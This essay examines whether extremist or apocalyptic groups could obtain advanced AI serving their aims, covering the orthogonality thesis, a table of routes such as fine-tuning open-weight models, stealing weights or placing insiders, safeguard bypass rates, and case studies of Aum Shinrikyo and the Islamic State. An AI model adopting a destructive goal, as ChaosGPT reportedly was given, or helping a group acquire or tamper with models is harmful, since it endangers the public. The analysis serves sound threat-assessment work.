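# Could extremist or apocalyptic groups fund advanced AI that serves their aims?

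## The question and what a group would need

Most advanced AI comes from companies that sell it. They train their systems to answer questions, write software and do office work, and to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons. The question here is whether an extremist or apocalyptic group could get an advanced system that works for the group's ends instead. This matters both to terrorism researchers, who study what violent groups want and what they manage to build, and to AI safety researchers, who study what goals an AI system could have and who might give it those goals. The AI safety side of the question starts from a philosophical claim called the orthogonality thesis.

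### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Earning money to pay the rent is not a final goal, because it serves another end. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not imply wisdom or decency. So a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like that than to give it human values.

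The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and it doesn't support any claim about which minds people will build. Bostrom added in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible and still hard to engineer.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in 2013. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down would never start pursuing it. Setting such cases aside, Armstrong argues that if no effective agent with some goal G can exist, then a human society that badly wanted to build one would have to fail, even with a million years, huge resources and excellent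 training in AI. The society need not share G. It might want to build the agent because a powerful and truthful being has promised great rewards for success and destruction for failure, and has added that nobody will ever run the finished program. A rich society that set out to achieve G directly would also have to fail, because an organised society is itself a kind of agent. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to disagree, since people have organised themselves quite effectively around all sorts of goals.

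Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, makes a similar point in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the now-defunct explainer website Arbital. He imagines aliens offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would yield and picking the best one, and they would still remember to grow food. If paid humans can work this out, a machine could too, and it would act on the answers without payment because its goal is to make paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that such a machine is possible, and the strong form adds that it need be no more complicated or twisted than the goal itself requires.

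Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital article that 99% confidence was far too high. Perhaps systems that aim only to spread and gain influence have a built-in advantage over systems with other goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

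The question about fanatics doesn't depend on the full thesis, because a sect would be expected to fund an AI with human goals. It needs only a weaker claim from Armstrong's paper, that if we can build human-level AI, we can probably build one with any goal that a human being has had. Armstrong's examples of clever people with terrible aims include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to his victims, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. Even a critic who thinks that evolution ties values to intelligence has to accept that it also produced intelligent people with aims like these.

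The bigger weakness, for this purpose, is that both thought experiments assume the builders have all the resources they need. Armstrong's society has a million years and Yudkowsky's aliens have an unlimited budget, while a sect would have a few years, limited money and a need to avoid the police. Armstrong says that real AI will come from a specific team using specific methods, and that the team will probably aim for a narrow part of the space of possible goals, which makes the team's membership the important factor.

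### Why fanatics come into it

The natural reply to the paperclip story is that nobody would build such a system. Bostrom makes a similar argument, that if we know who will build a system and they are competent, we can predict its goals from theirs. For commercial developers this prediction is fairly reassuring, because a company needs customers, and customers mostly want an assistant that is useful, lawful and unremarkable.

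A group that lives on donations, tithes or looted oil has no such customers to lose. It could be a real-life counterpart to Yudkowsky's aliens, a strange buyer with money to spend. We also can't rely much on a sufficiently clever machine discovering morality by itself because, as Armstrong points out, designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to prevent it.

In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who published earlier work as Phil Torres, argues that an estimate of the risk has to cover the people as well as the tools. Torres compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, many kinds of planet-destroying weapon exist and almost everyone has access to them, but everyone is peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can get it, but the population consists of psychopaths. The second world is more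 dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if somebody discovers a recipe for a rogue AI and it becomes generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people would be enough. That seems right, but it depends mostly on the condition, because an accessible recipe means that money, skill and engineering are no longer obstacles. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* separates these issues more carefully. One statement for experts to judge concerns whether, within ten years and without new regulation, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. A separate statement concerns whether someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic task.

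A group with no customers to please may still want an AI it can control, because a leader who enjoys obedience from his followers will probably want it from his AI too.

### Tool, believer or accident

An AI system could "serve" a fanatic in quite different senses. In one sense, it is simply an obedient tool. An insurgent might ask a commercial chatbot to translate recruitment leaflets, and it would do so as it would for a shopkeeper, without any commitment to his cause. He would lose that help if the company closed his account.

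A sect might train an autonomous system to bring about the end of the world, and the system might keep pursuing that goal after the sect's leader has died, gone to prison or changed his mind. Such a system would be a goal-divergent AI, meaning one whose own final goals are far from those that commercial developers aim for and most people would accept.

A group could also end up with an AI whose goal nobody intended. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, gives the example of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that has the goal of eliminating human sadness. It might do so by eliminating humans, since there can be no human sadness without them. A well-meaning charity or a doomsday cult could make this mistake, and a group that works in secret, in a hurry and with no outside experts to object seems more likely than most to make it. The result would also be a goal-divergent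 AI, even if the cult also opposed its goal.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. The sect with its apocalyptic AI fits two of these categories, because both the sect and the AI intend to kill. The leaflet translator falls far short of a catastrophe on that scale.

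A machine that holds a goal is harder to build than a tool, which only has to follow instructions. The machine has to keep its goal in new situations and when nobody is watching, and the leading companies cannot yet guarantee this for the goals they want. A sect that wanted an AI to pursue destruction reliably would face much the same alignment problem as a company that wants a reliable assistant, and it would have fewer engineers to work on it.

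### What different groups want

In *Agential Risks*, Torres asks who would deliberately press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. An agent that wants human extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else dead, which rules out most states and most political terrorists. Many groups have met one of these conditions. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate sect, for example, killed themselves in 1997 but did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions, but says that one could well emerge.

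*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) classifies dangerous actors by their aims, which it treats separately from their motives. The aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Groups can also use AI to persuade, spy and organise, so this report has to include aims closer to ordinary extremism.

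The most extreme people want to end humanity. Some versions of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering, seem to imply that we should do this, as the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958. Some radical environmentalists have recommended it outright. *The desire to end the world* mentions ChaosGPT, an early AI agent whose maker gave it the explicit goal of destroying the world.

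Others want to end a civilisation without wiping out the human species. Kaczynski, for example, hoped industrial society would collapse. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is usually placed near this category because it preached a coming world war, although scholars dispute its actual aims.

A third aim is to impose a doctrine. Al-Qaeda wants Islamic law enforced everywhere, which requires living people to obey it. Groups that want to win a war also need people to survive. As Torres notes, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

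Real groups are hard to classify. *Agential Risks*, from August 2016, cites the Islamic State as a movement that has advocated something like omnicide, the killing of everyone. A shorter article that Torres published that December says the group has a practical reason to avoid weapons of total destruction, since they would spoil its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both readings have some basis, as the group preached the apocalypse and also collected taxes. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Meggitt's finding that apocalyptic talk in such groups rises and falls with their fortunes, and that leaders use it to recruit and keep members. Sermons are therefore weak evidence of what a group would ask an AI to do, and its spending is probably better evidence.

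*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers a wider range of actors, listing eleven kinds that might deliberately make a malevolent AI. Doomsday cults are on the list, as are militaries, governments, monopolists, hackers and ordinary criminals, who want dominance, money or somebody else to take the blame. It also includes people who deny that AI is risky and drop all caution to prove it. The list is a useful reminder that cults are not the only possible source of such an AI. It doesn't show how common each kind of actor is, because Pistono and Yampolskiy did not count how many had tried anything or would know how to begin.

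Most extremists would want AI as a tool, because a movement that needs converts, taxpayers or territory has little use for a system that pursues apocalyptic goals of its own. Few groups might want such a system, and even fewer seem to have the means to get one. According to *Who shapes global risk*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman searched for groups with both the will and the capability to destroy the world and found none.

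### Ways to get a system

What a group would have to pay for depends on how it gets its system, and this takes a little machine learning to explain.

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, a computer gives it a piece of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and then adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

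Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so it can change how the model behaves everywhere. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation ("you are a polite assistant for a bank"). Its effect is much shallower because it doesn't change the weights.

A group's options also depend on how it can access a model. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and alter them. A group then has five routes to AI that serves its aims.

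| Route | What the group does | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Gets chips and data, hires specialists, starts from nothing | The cost, and the number of outsiders who might notice |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | Downloads the weights and trains them further on its own examples | The limits of the original model, and of the group's own engineers |
| Instruct a hosted model | Opens an account and writes prompts | Refusals, monitoring and the loss of the account |
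| Steal a model | Copies a developer's private weights, then runs them on its own machines | The developer's security, and the hardware needed afterwards |
| Place an insider | Gets a sympathiser into a developer, to copy weights or tamper with training | Vetting, and colleagues who check each other's work |

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy warned that widely shared code could let people with little technical skill turn a safe AI product into a malevolent one. They admitted that they did not know how to prevent this, since openness also helps people who fix faults. Their warning has more force now that openly released models are good. The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A group that downloads one gets most of the benefit of the developer's enormous spending, and the developer cannot take the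 copy back. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, uses a definition of dangerous "dual-use" models that still covers a model when its developer has added safeguards.

Developers keep control of the models they host, but that control is imperfect. The International AI Safety Report describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But getting a forbidden answer this way gives someone only temporary use of the model, and doesn't change its weights or the goals its developer trained into it.

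### Five conditions

Whichever route it takes, a group has to meet five conditions: it must want such a system, pay for it, find the necessary skills, avoid being stopped, and get its aim into a system that is capable enough.

Someone with authority in the group would have to want the project in practice, not just in rhetoric, preferring it to rifles, broadcasting or a new temple even while nothing works. The group would have to pay for machines, electricity and the wages of anyone who does not work for faith. It would also need skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not convey. It might be stopped by police, intelligence agencies, chip sellers, cloud companies, AI developers or its own defectors.

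The last condition requires a model that is both capable and committed to the group's aim, two requirements that are easy to confuse. A group might make a small model thoroughly fanatical, but the model would not be good at much. Or it might use a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and find that only the prompt ties the model to the group's aim. How capable the model must be depends on that aim. A model that writes passable leaflets is enough for recruitment, but a group that wants to end the world would need a far more capable one.

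The conditions clearly aren't independent, so multiplying the chances of meeting each one doesn't give a group's chance of success. With an even chance of meeting each of the five, that method would give one in 32. However, a group with more money can hire more skilled people. A bigger project also needs more staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. A hosted model is cheap and needs little expertise, but the company most able to cut the group off can then see what it is doing.

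*Who shapes global risk* summarises Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model of biological attacks. In the model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, including having the idea, testing it, evading capture and scaling it up, and each step is harder for those with fewer resources. Weak actors are far more numerous, but the few powerful ones are more likely to complete the chain. Sandberg and Nelson allow that this could change if technology makes the steps considerably easier. For AI, cheap training and downloadable weights would be changes of that kind.

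## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich sect with scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, had far more money and scientific training than most apocalyptic groups. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet found outside a state. Aum isn't known to have tried to build an AI, and there was little AI to build in the early 1990s. But we know in some detail how it came to want an unusual weapon, and how well it managed to pay for it, find people who could make it and keep the police away.

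### From saving the world to attacking it

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo with fifteen followers. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partially sighted acupuncturist who sold herbal remedies. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, in 1987 he started talking about the end of the world, but at the time he taught that Aum could prevent it if enough people became enlightened. Followers gave up their families and careers to help.

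Too few people joined, and the sect became violent well before it had any special weapons. In autumn 1988 a follower died during ascetic training, and the leaders covered it up. A few months later a man who had helped with the cover-up decided to leave and tell the public, and Asahara ordered his murder. He justified it with *poa*, a doctrine he had adapted so that killing someone could count as saving the victim's spirit. In November 1989, members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers, a doctor, said he had felt elated when Asahara picked him.

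Asahara also founded a political party to compete in the parliamentary elections of February 1990. According to Bleek, Aum spent millions of dollars on the campaign and got very few votes. Every candidate lost, including Asahara, and the press mocked them. Asahara blamed a conspiracy. At a seminar on the island of Ishigaki that spring, he announced that the apocalypse was now inevitable, that only his followers would survive it, and that people who had rejected Aum deserved punishment. The sect set up its first biological weapons laboratory at about the same time.

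Bleek thinks the election triggered the shift from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. The dates fit, and although the election can't explain the earlier murders, it seems to have changed who the victims would be. While planning to kill Sakamoto, Asahara had asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and somebody said botulinum. He didn't order them to get it until after the election, when he wanted to use it on the public. By then about a dozen people in his inner circle had taken part in serious crimes, which made it hard for them to leave.

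Accounts differ on how much of a plan Aum had. Yoshihiro Inoue, the sect's "intelligence minister", testified that Asahara wanted to control the world by releasing sarin in Japan and the United States, murdering the emperor and bribing Russia. An interview in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes the subway attack as an improvised response to a coming police raid, and says that Asahara had been preparing a much larger release over Tokyo for that November, which he hoped would start a third world war. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who covered Aum for years, doesn't believe in any grand design. In The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003), she blamed the crimes on the impulses of a man who didn't think about consequences.

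These accounts are more compatible than they look, because an impulsive man can have enormous ambitions. Asahara first predicted Armageddon for 1999, then for 1997 and finally for 1995, so anyone asked to build his aims into a machine would have had to keep revising them. Aum also expected its members to survive the disaster, so it didn't meet both of Torres's conditions for wanting human extinction, and an AI that killed everyone would have failed by Aum's standards.

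### A billion dollars and a ministry of science

Most of what we know about Aum's resources comes from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a statement by staff who interviewed officials and former members in the months after the subway attack. It cites Japanese government estimates that put Aum's assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. The assets included sixteen properties in eleven prefectures, a large helicopter, boats and gold bars. Police reportedly found the equivalent of $7 million in cash in one building.

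Much of Aum's wealth came from its followers. The sect taught that the only way to survive Armageddon was to renounce worldly possessions, and followers gave theirs to Aum. Their gifts ranged from telephone cards worth a few dollars to homes in Tokyo worth millions. The sect also charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and $20 for a small bottle of his bath water. Japanese law gave religious bodies strong protection, so Aum could threaten to move into a town and then take money to go away. One community paid $9.2 million. Aum also ran noodle restaurants, a fitness club, a telephone dating service and a babysitting firm, and Japanese government sources concluded that it made and sold illegal drugs.

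Aum's largest business was selling computers. Japanese press reports, citing police sources, said that Aum had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years. About $300 million of that went from its computer company to a supplier in Taiwan for machines and parts. Much of Aum's billion dollars in assets wasn't readily available for research, because a computer importer has to spend most of its revenue on more computers, and land and buildings are slow to sell. Bleek writes only that Aum was willing to spend millions on its unconventional weapons. Still, a billion dollars in assets would pay for a capable AI model, if not a leading one, and Aum's weapons probably didn't fail for lack of money.

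The sect also had a large membership to draw on. Most experts and officials who spoke to the Senate staff put it at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide, with the majority in Russia. Bleek puts the number in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Asahara organised the sect like a government, with 24 ministries and agencies and a secretariat headed by his eleven-year-old daughter. The Ministry of Science and Technology reportedly had more than 300 members, though only some were skilled scientists.

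Several of the leaders had good technical backgrounds:

- Hideo Murai, the science minister, had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research and development at Kobe Steel.
- Masami Tsuchiya, the chief scientist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. He reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university.
- Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then gone on to doctoral work in virology.
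- Fumihiro Joyu had a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Waseda University and had been an engineer at Japan's space agency.

Aum recruited an AI specialist, Joyu, but gave him a job in public relations. He replaced Asahara as the sect's spokesman.

Aum also sought people with particular skills. It recruited soldiers and police officers, and it appears to have targeted companies with know-how it needed. In Russia, according to a press report, it asked prospective members to choose from 24 fields of interest, and the top three were physics, chemistry and biology. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations visited the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that an employee there belonged to Aum.

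Egawa points to the training to explain why people like this obeyed Asahara. The sect kept them short of food and sleep, and sometimes locked them in a cell to listen to recordings of his sermons. In some rituals they took LSD and then meditated in front of his photograph. Eventually they treated their doubts as a personal fault, because they believed only Asahara could see the whole picture. Others stayed because they were afraid, or because they had given the sect everything they owned. This produced people who would carry out any order, but it was a very bad way to run a laboratory, since a scientist who suspects that an experiment has failed is supposed to say so.

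### What the weapons programmes produced

Aum started with botulinum toxin. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, the most detailed study of the weapons programmes, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) estimate from members' accounts that the sect made about 450 tonnes of what it believed was a toxic product. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. The spraying harmed nobody, and the authorities didn't notice it. One member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness.

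The anthrax programme did no better. The bacteria came from a vaccine strain, which doesn't cause the disease in people the way a weapon would need to. Two key members said they knew this and intended to use genetic engineering to make the strain lethal. Bleek thinks this was almost certainly beyond them. When Aum released the material from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and some birds and pets may have died. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

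Aum succeeded with sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. On 20 March 1995, it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin at rush hour, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. Police raided the sect two days later and arrested hundreds of members. In July 2018, Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers.

The sect's other projects ranged from poor to far-fetched. It planned to make as many as 1,000 assault rifles, and police say that over 100 members worked on them, but the Senate staff judged its preparations for conventional war basically unsuccessful. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for information on earthquake machines. They bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Australia, hoping to mine uranium there. A notebook belonging to Kiyohide Hayakawa, the sect's construction minister,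 included the question of how much a nuclear warhead costs, followed by several prices.

### Why money and degrees weren't enough

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study of Aum for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In announcing the first edition, CNAS (2011) said his team had interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect. Some were on death row. According to Bleek, nobody had previously questioned them in detail about the biological programme, because Japanese investigators cared more about the weapons that had killed people. The study is valuable, but much of it relies on what convicted men remembered, many years later, about work they had done badly. Bleek isn't a fully independent check on the study either, because he worked on the early stages of the research.

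The best-known finding is that growing bacteria takes tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said at the launch, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He contrasted this with chemistry, in which someone with the right training can follow a recipe. Endo was a virologist, and working with viruses hadn't taught him how to handle bacteria. Tsuchiya, who reportedly confessed to leading the sarin team, was an organic chemist working in his own field. Only the programme with the well-matched specialist killed people. We can't tell from two programmes whether the chemistry was easier or the chemist was better, and probably both are true. Either way, the exact training of one or two people seems to have mattered more than the other 300 members of the ministry.

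Asahara's leadership was another problem. Bleek could find no outside event that explained Aum's return to biological weapons in 1992, which seems to have been a whim. He sees the same short attention span and lack of interest in technical difficulties in the sect's efforts to buy military hardware. According to CNAS, senior members who ran the programmes often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. He was therefore choosing between projects on the basis of unreliable reports.

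The sect was also in a hurry. It began producing anthrax in bulk without any evidence that its strain could cause disease. It tested its botulinum product on mice, which stayed healthy, but still sprayed the product around Tokyo from trucks. A lack of tacit knowledge can't explain that decision, because recognizing that the test had failed required no hands-on experience with bacteria.

Fear of the police also disrupted Aum's weapons work. In autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police didn't know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but its leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work didn't resume until 1992. Aum also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it thought investigators could trace an order. Danzig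 considers paranoia an important source of disruption in programmes like this one.

Rosenau (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, before any of these interviews. He suggests that cult-like organisations may be the least suited to such complicated work, because a paranoid, violent atmosphere full of fantasies is bad for scientific judgement. If he is right, the qualities that make a group want a doomsday weapon also make it worse at building one. This would be good news for AI as well, because groups that wanted a system for such aims would have more trouble finding the skill to build it.

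There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, Bleek thinks Aum's troubles came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might avoid some of them. He adds that Aum would have met several further obstacles if it had got past the first, so competence alone might not have saved the biological programme. Second, Aum kept trying. It went from botulinum to anthrax and back to botulinum, while also working on chemical weapons, until something worked. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, because most cults have bizarre and useless ideas but one chamber is loaded.

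The other reason is that the police pursuit of Aum was "remarkably lax", as Danzig's study puts it. One of Sakamoto's killers dropped an Aum badge at the scene, and Egawa believes that this helped the sect, since people thought that the real culprits would never have been so obvious. On 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported on its front page that there were traces of sarin in the soil outside an Aum building. The police were later heavily criticised for their inertia, according to an account by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). When they finally planned a raid, soldiers who belonged to Aum warned the sect. Fear of a raid had delayed the weapons programmes in 1990, but this time it led Aum's leaders to launch their worst attack, on the subway.

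Asahara blamed the failures on the Americans, who he decided had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government planned such a deception. But Asahara did choose his first mass weapon by reputation, asking which poison was the most potent. A leader with the same habits today could easily become interested in AI because important people keep calling it dangerous.

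We shouldn't conclude too much from one sect, and Bleek warns that Aum's peculiarities make it a shaky basis for generalisation. It gets so much attention partly because there are few comparable cases. Reader, in *Globally Aum*, points out that Aum was one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, yet it has had more influence abroad than any other, mainly on security policy.

### Break-ins and software contracts

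Aum also tried to steal technology. In November 1994, police arrested followers on suspicion of breaking into a laser laboratory belonging to the electronics company NEC. The burglars had left a portable computer and floppy disks behind. When police arrested their main suspect, they found sketches of the interiors of six major electronics firms and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. Police suspected that sympathisers inside the firms had supplied the sketches.

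The following month, Aum got into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre in Hiroshima. According to news accounts cited in *Pair Tied to Cult Arrested for Allegedly Seeking Secrets* (Los Angeles Times, 1995), a senior researcher there smuggled in a sergeant from an elite parachute regiment, who used a portable computer to try to copy weapons secrets from the company's machines. Mitsubishi said it kept no military secrets there. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the company had acknowledged a theft but denied that the data related to defence.

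Neither burglary is known to have helped Aum build anything. But someone might steal an AI model's weights in much the same way as in the Mitsubishi burglary, with an insider opening the door and an accomplice copying files. Aum would still have had to build a laser from the stolen research, whereas a stolen model would be ready to run on suitable computers.

The sect's real success with computers came after the subway attack, when Asahara was in jail and a court had declared Aum bankrupt. In March 2000, investigators linked it to five software firms known as the M Group. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) reported that followers were suspected of having written programs for more than 90 clients who did not know they were dealing with Aum, including Honda, the telephone company NTT and the Defense Agency, then Japan's defence ministry. The first contracts dated from 1996. Press reports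 collected in *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* (2000) by CESNUR, an Italian centre that studies new religions, give later counts of about 140 and 190 clients.

The M Group worked as a subcontractor, often for other subcontractors. Its roughly 40 programmers were all Aum members who worked for little or no pay, so it could bid 30 to 40 percent below the market price. Many had studied computer science at leading universities, and some had been systems engineers at big software companies. Japan was short of programmers, and customers were generally pleased with the group's work.

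One of those customers was the Tokyo police, who ordered a vehicle-management system from IBM Japan in late 1997. Part of the work passed through two other companies to an Aum firm called Vainqueur. The test data included details of 115 police vehicles in active use, 63 of them unmarked. The police discovered the connection in February 1998, about a month before the system was due. They replaced the software, changed number plates and told only a few senior officials. Two years later, Japan's army was about to start using a communications system when it learned that an Aum firm might have written some of the software, so it held the system back. The Japan Times reported that the system's firewall had been open to penetration during development.

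Nobody showed that Aum had sabotaged anything. Security officials suspected hidden ways into the software but offered no proof that the sect could use them or wanted to. Joyu said the work was purely commercial, and an anonymous member said the firms had supplied good products at low prices and done no harm. This may well be true, since the sect needed income and had promised to compensate its victims. But Aum was perhaps the most distrusted organisation in Japan, and it still got its code into government systems for about four years. Police found most of the client list during raids over a member who had rented an office under a false name.

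The software firms suggest that Aum's members could do some technical work competently. One difference is that paying customers could check and reject the programmers' products, whereas the weapons teams answered to Asahara. The programmers also had experience in their field, and business software is much easier to make than biological weapons or a frontier AI model. But 40 trained programmers working almost for free are a better guide than the accidents in Aum's weapons program to how well a sect would adapt an existing AI model.

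### Which obstacles would return in an AI project

The supply problem would mostly disappear. Aum never got hold of bacteria that could do what it wanted, and it was too afraid of being traced to order them. A sect today can download an open-weight model that already works. Copies of the model are identical to the original and, unlike bacteria, don't die or become contaminated through careless handling. The sect can also use the model without much of the tacit knowledge that went into training it. It would need that knowledge to train a large model from scratch, since written descriptions leave out a good deal of what engineers learn from runs that went wrong.

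Testing an AI model would also be far easier. Aum had to try its weapons on animals, or release them from a truck when the wind was right, to learn whether they worked. A programmer can change a model, ask it a hundred questions and see the answers the same day. Failed attempts don't poison the staff or produce smells that neighbours complain about, so a group can make many more of them. Aum was persistent, and persistence is more useful when each attempt takes little effort.

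But quick tests only help people who accept the results, and Aum didn't accept the results of its tests on mice. A chatbot might make this weakness worse. If Asahara's engineers had shown him a model that preached in his style and agreed with everything he said, he would probably have been delighted, and they would have had no reason to mention that it couldn't plan anything complicated. It's also much harder to test whether a model will keep a goal in unfamiliar situations than whether it can recite one. A group in which nobody may contradict the leader seems very likely to confuse the two.

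A leader's whims would do less damage to a small project than to a large one. Someone can fine-tune a model before the leader loses interest, but training a large model takes months of steady work and a lot of money committed in advance, which is the sort of project Aum kept abandoning.

Police raids would also be less disruptive. When Aum's leaders panicked in 1990, they lost their facilities and a good deal of time. A sect with a model could copy the weights to a drive and start again in another building, as long as it could get more machines. Outsiders might notice the machines, although a sect that sells computers could easily explain importing $300 million worth of them. Only a few companies now supply the specialised chips for training large models, so a very big order would be harder to hide than Aum's shipments of PC parts, but a small one probably wouldn't attract attention. The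 police would also have less to act on, because training a model on a guru's sermons is legal almost everywhere, unlike building a sarin plant.

Even if an AI designed a biological weapon for the sect, somebody would still have to grow the bacteria, so the sect would face Endo's problem again. Propaganda and fraud avoid this difficulty because they can be done entirely on a computer. Bringing about Armageddon without skilled people would take a far more capable AI, and no amount of copying and quick testing would produce one if the model the sect copied wasn't good enough.

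Aum's history offers little evidence about whether a sect could give an AI the sect's goals. Sarin kills people regardless of its makers' beliefs, so Aum didn't have to give its weapon any goals. It only had to make its followers loyal, which it did with hunger, drugs and fear, and even then some of them ran away.

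## The Islamic State: chemical weapons and drones

Unlike Aum, the Islamic State governed the territory where it built its weapons. The jihadist movement captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, declared a caliphate and ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria for about three years. It taxed millions of people and took over the University of Mosul, including its laboratories. It made chemical weapons and also bought and modified drones, so we can compare how well the same organisation did at two different kinds of project.

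### The income and bills of a state

*Caliphate in Decline* (Heibner, Neumann and colleagues, 2017), a report for the research centre ICSR at King's College London, put the group's income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The main sources were taxes and fees; oil; and looting, confiscations and fines. Ransoms and stolen antiquities were harder to quantify but probably brought in much less. The report found no hard evidence that foreign donations still mattered.

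Other figures are higher. The Soufan Center, a security think tank, repeats a Forbes estimate of perhaps $3 billion a year. According to City A.M.'s *Islamic State earnings call*, the group announced in January 2015 that it expected to spend $2 billion and have $250 million left over. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and I would treat $1.9 billion as a ceiling.

ICSR's figures are also upper limits, and the group's income fell quickly because it depended on territory. King's College London's *The state of ISIS finances revealed* describes a model that relied on constant expansion, which supplied new people to fine and new assets to seize. By November 2016, according to ICSR, the group had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 percent in Syria.

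Little of this income seems to have gone into developing weapons. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that the committee in charge of making arms had a budget of just over $1 million a month, plus extra funds for raw materials. Without the extra funds, the budget was less than 1 percent of the 2014 ceiling. A movement that holds cities must pay fighters and run services, and the group's own accounts included monthly wages for the poor. Its income is therefore a poor guide to what it could have spent on an AI project.

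### Hundreds of staff and a crude product

Hundreds of people worked on the Islamic State's chemical weapons, and UN investigators found payroll records for more than 1,000 fighters who worked in arms production. The group advertised for scientists and technical experts, and drew recruits from countries including the United States, France and Britain. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, describes how Islamic State experts used the equipment and chemicals they found at the university.

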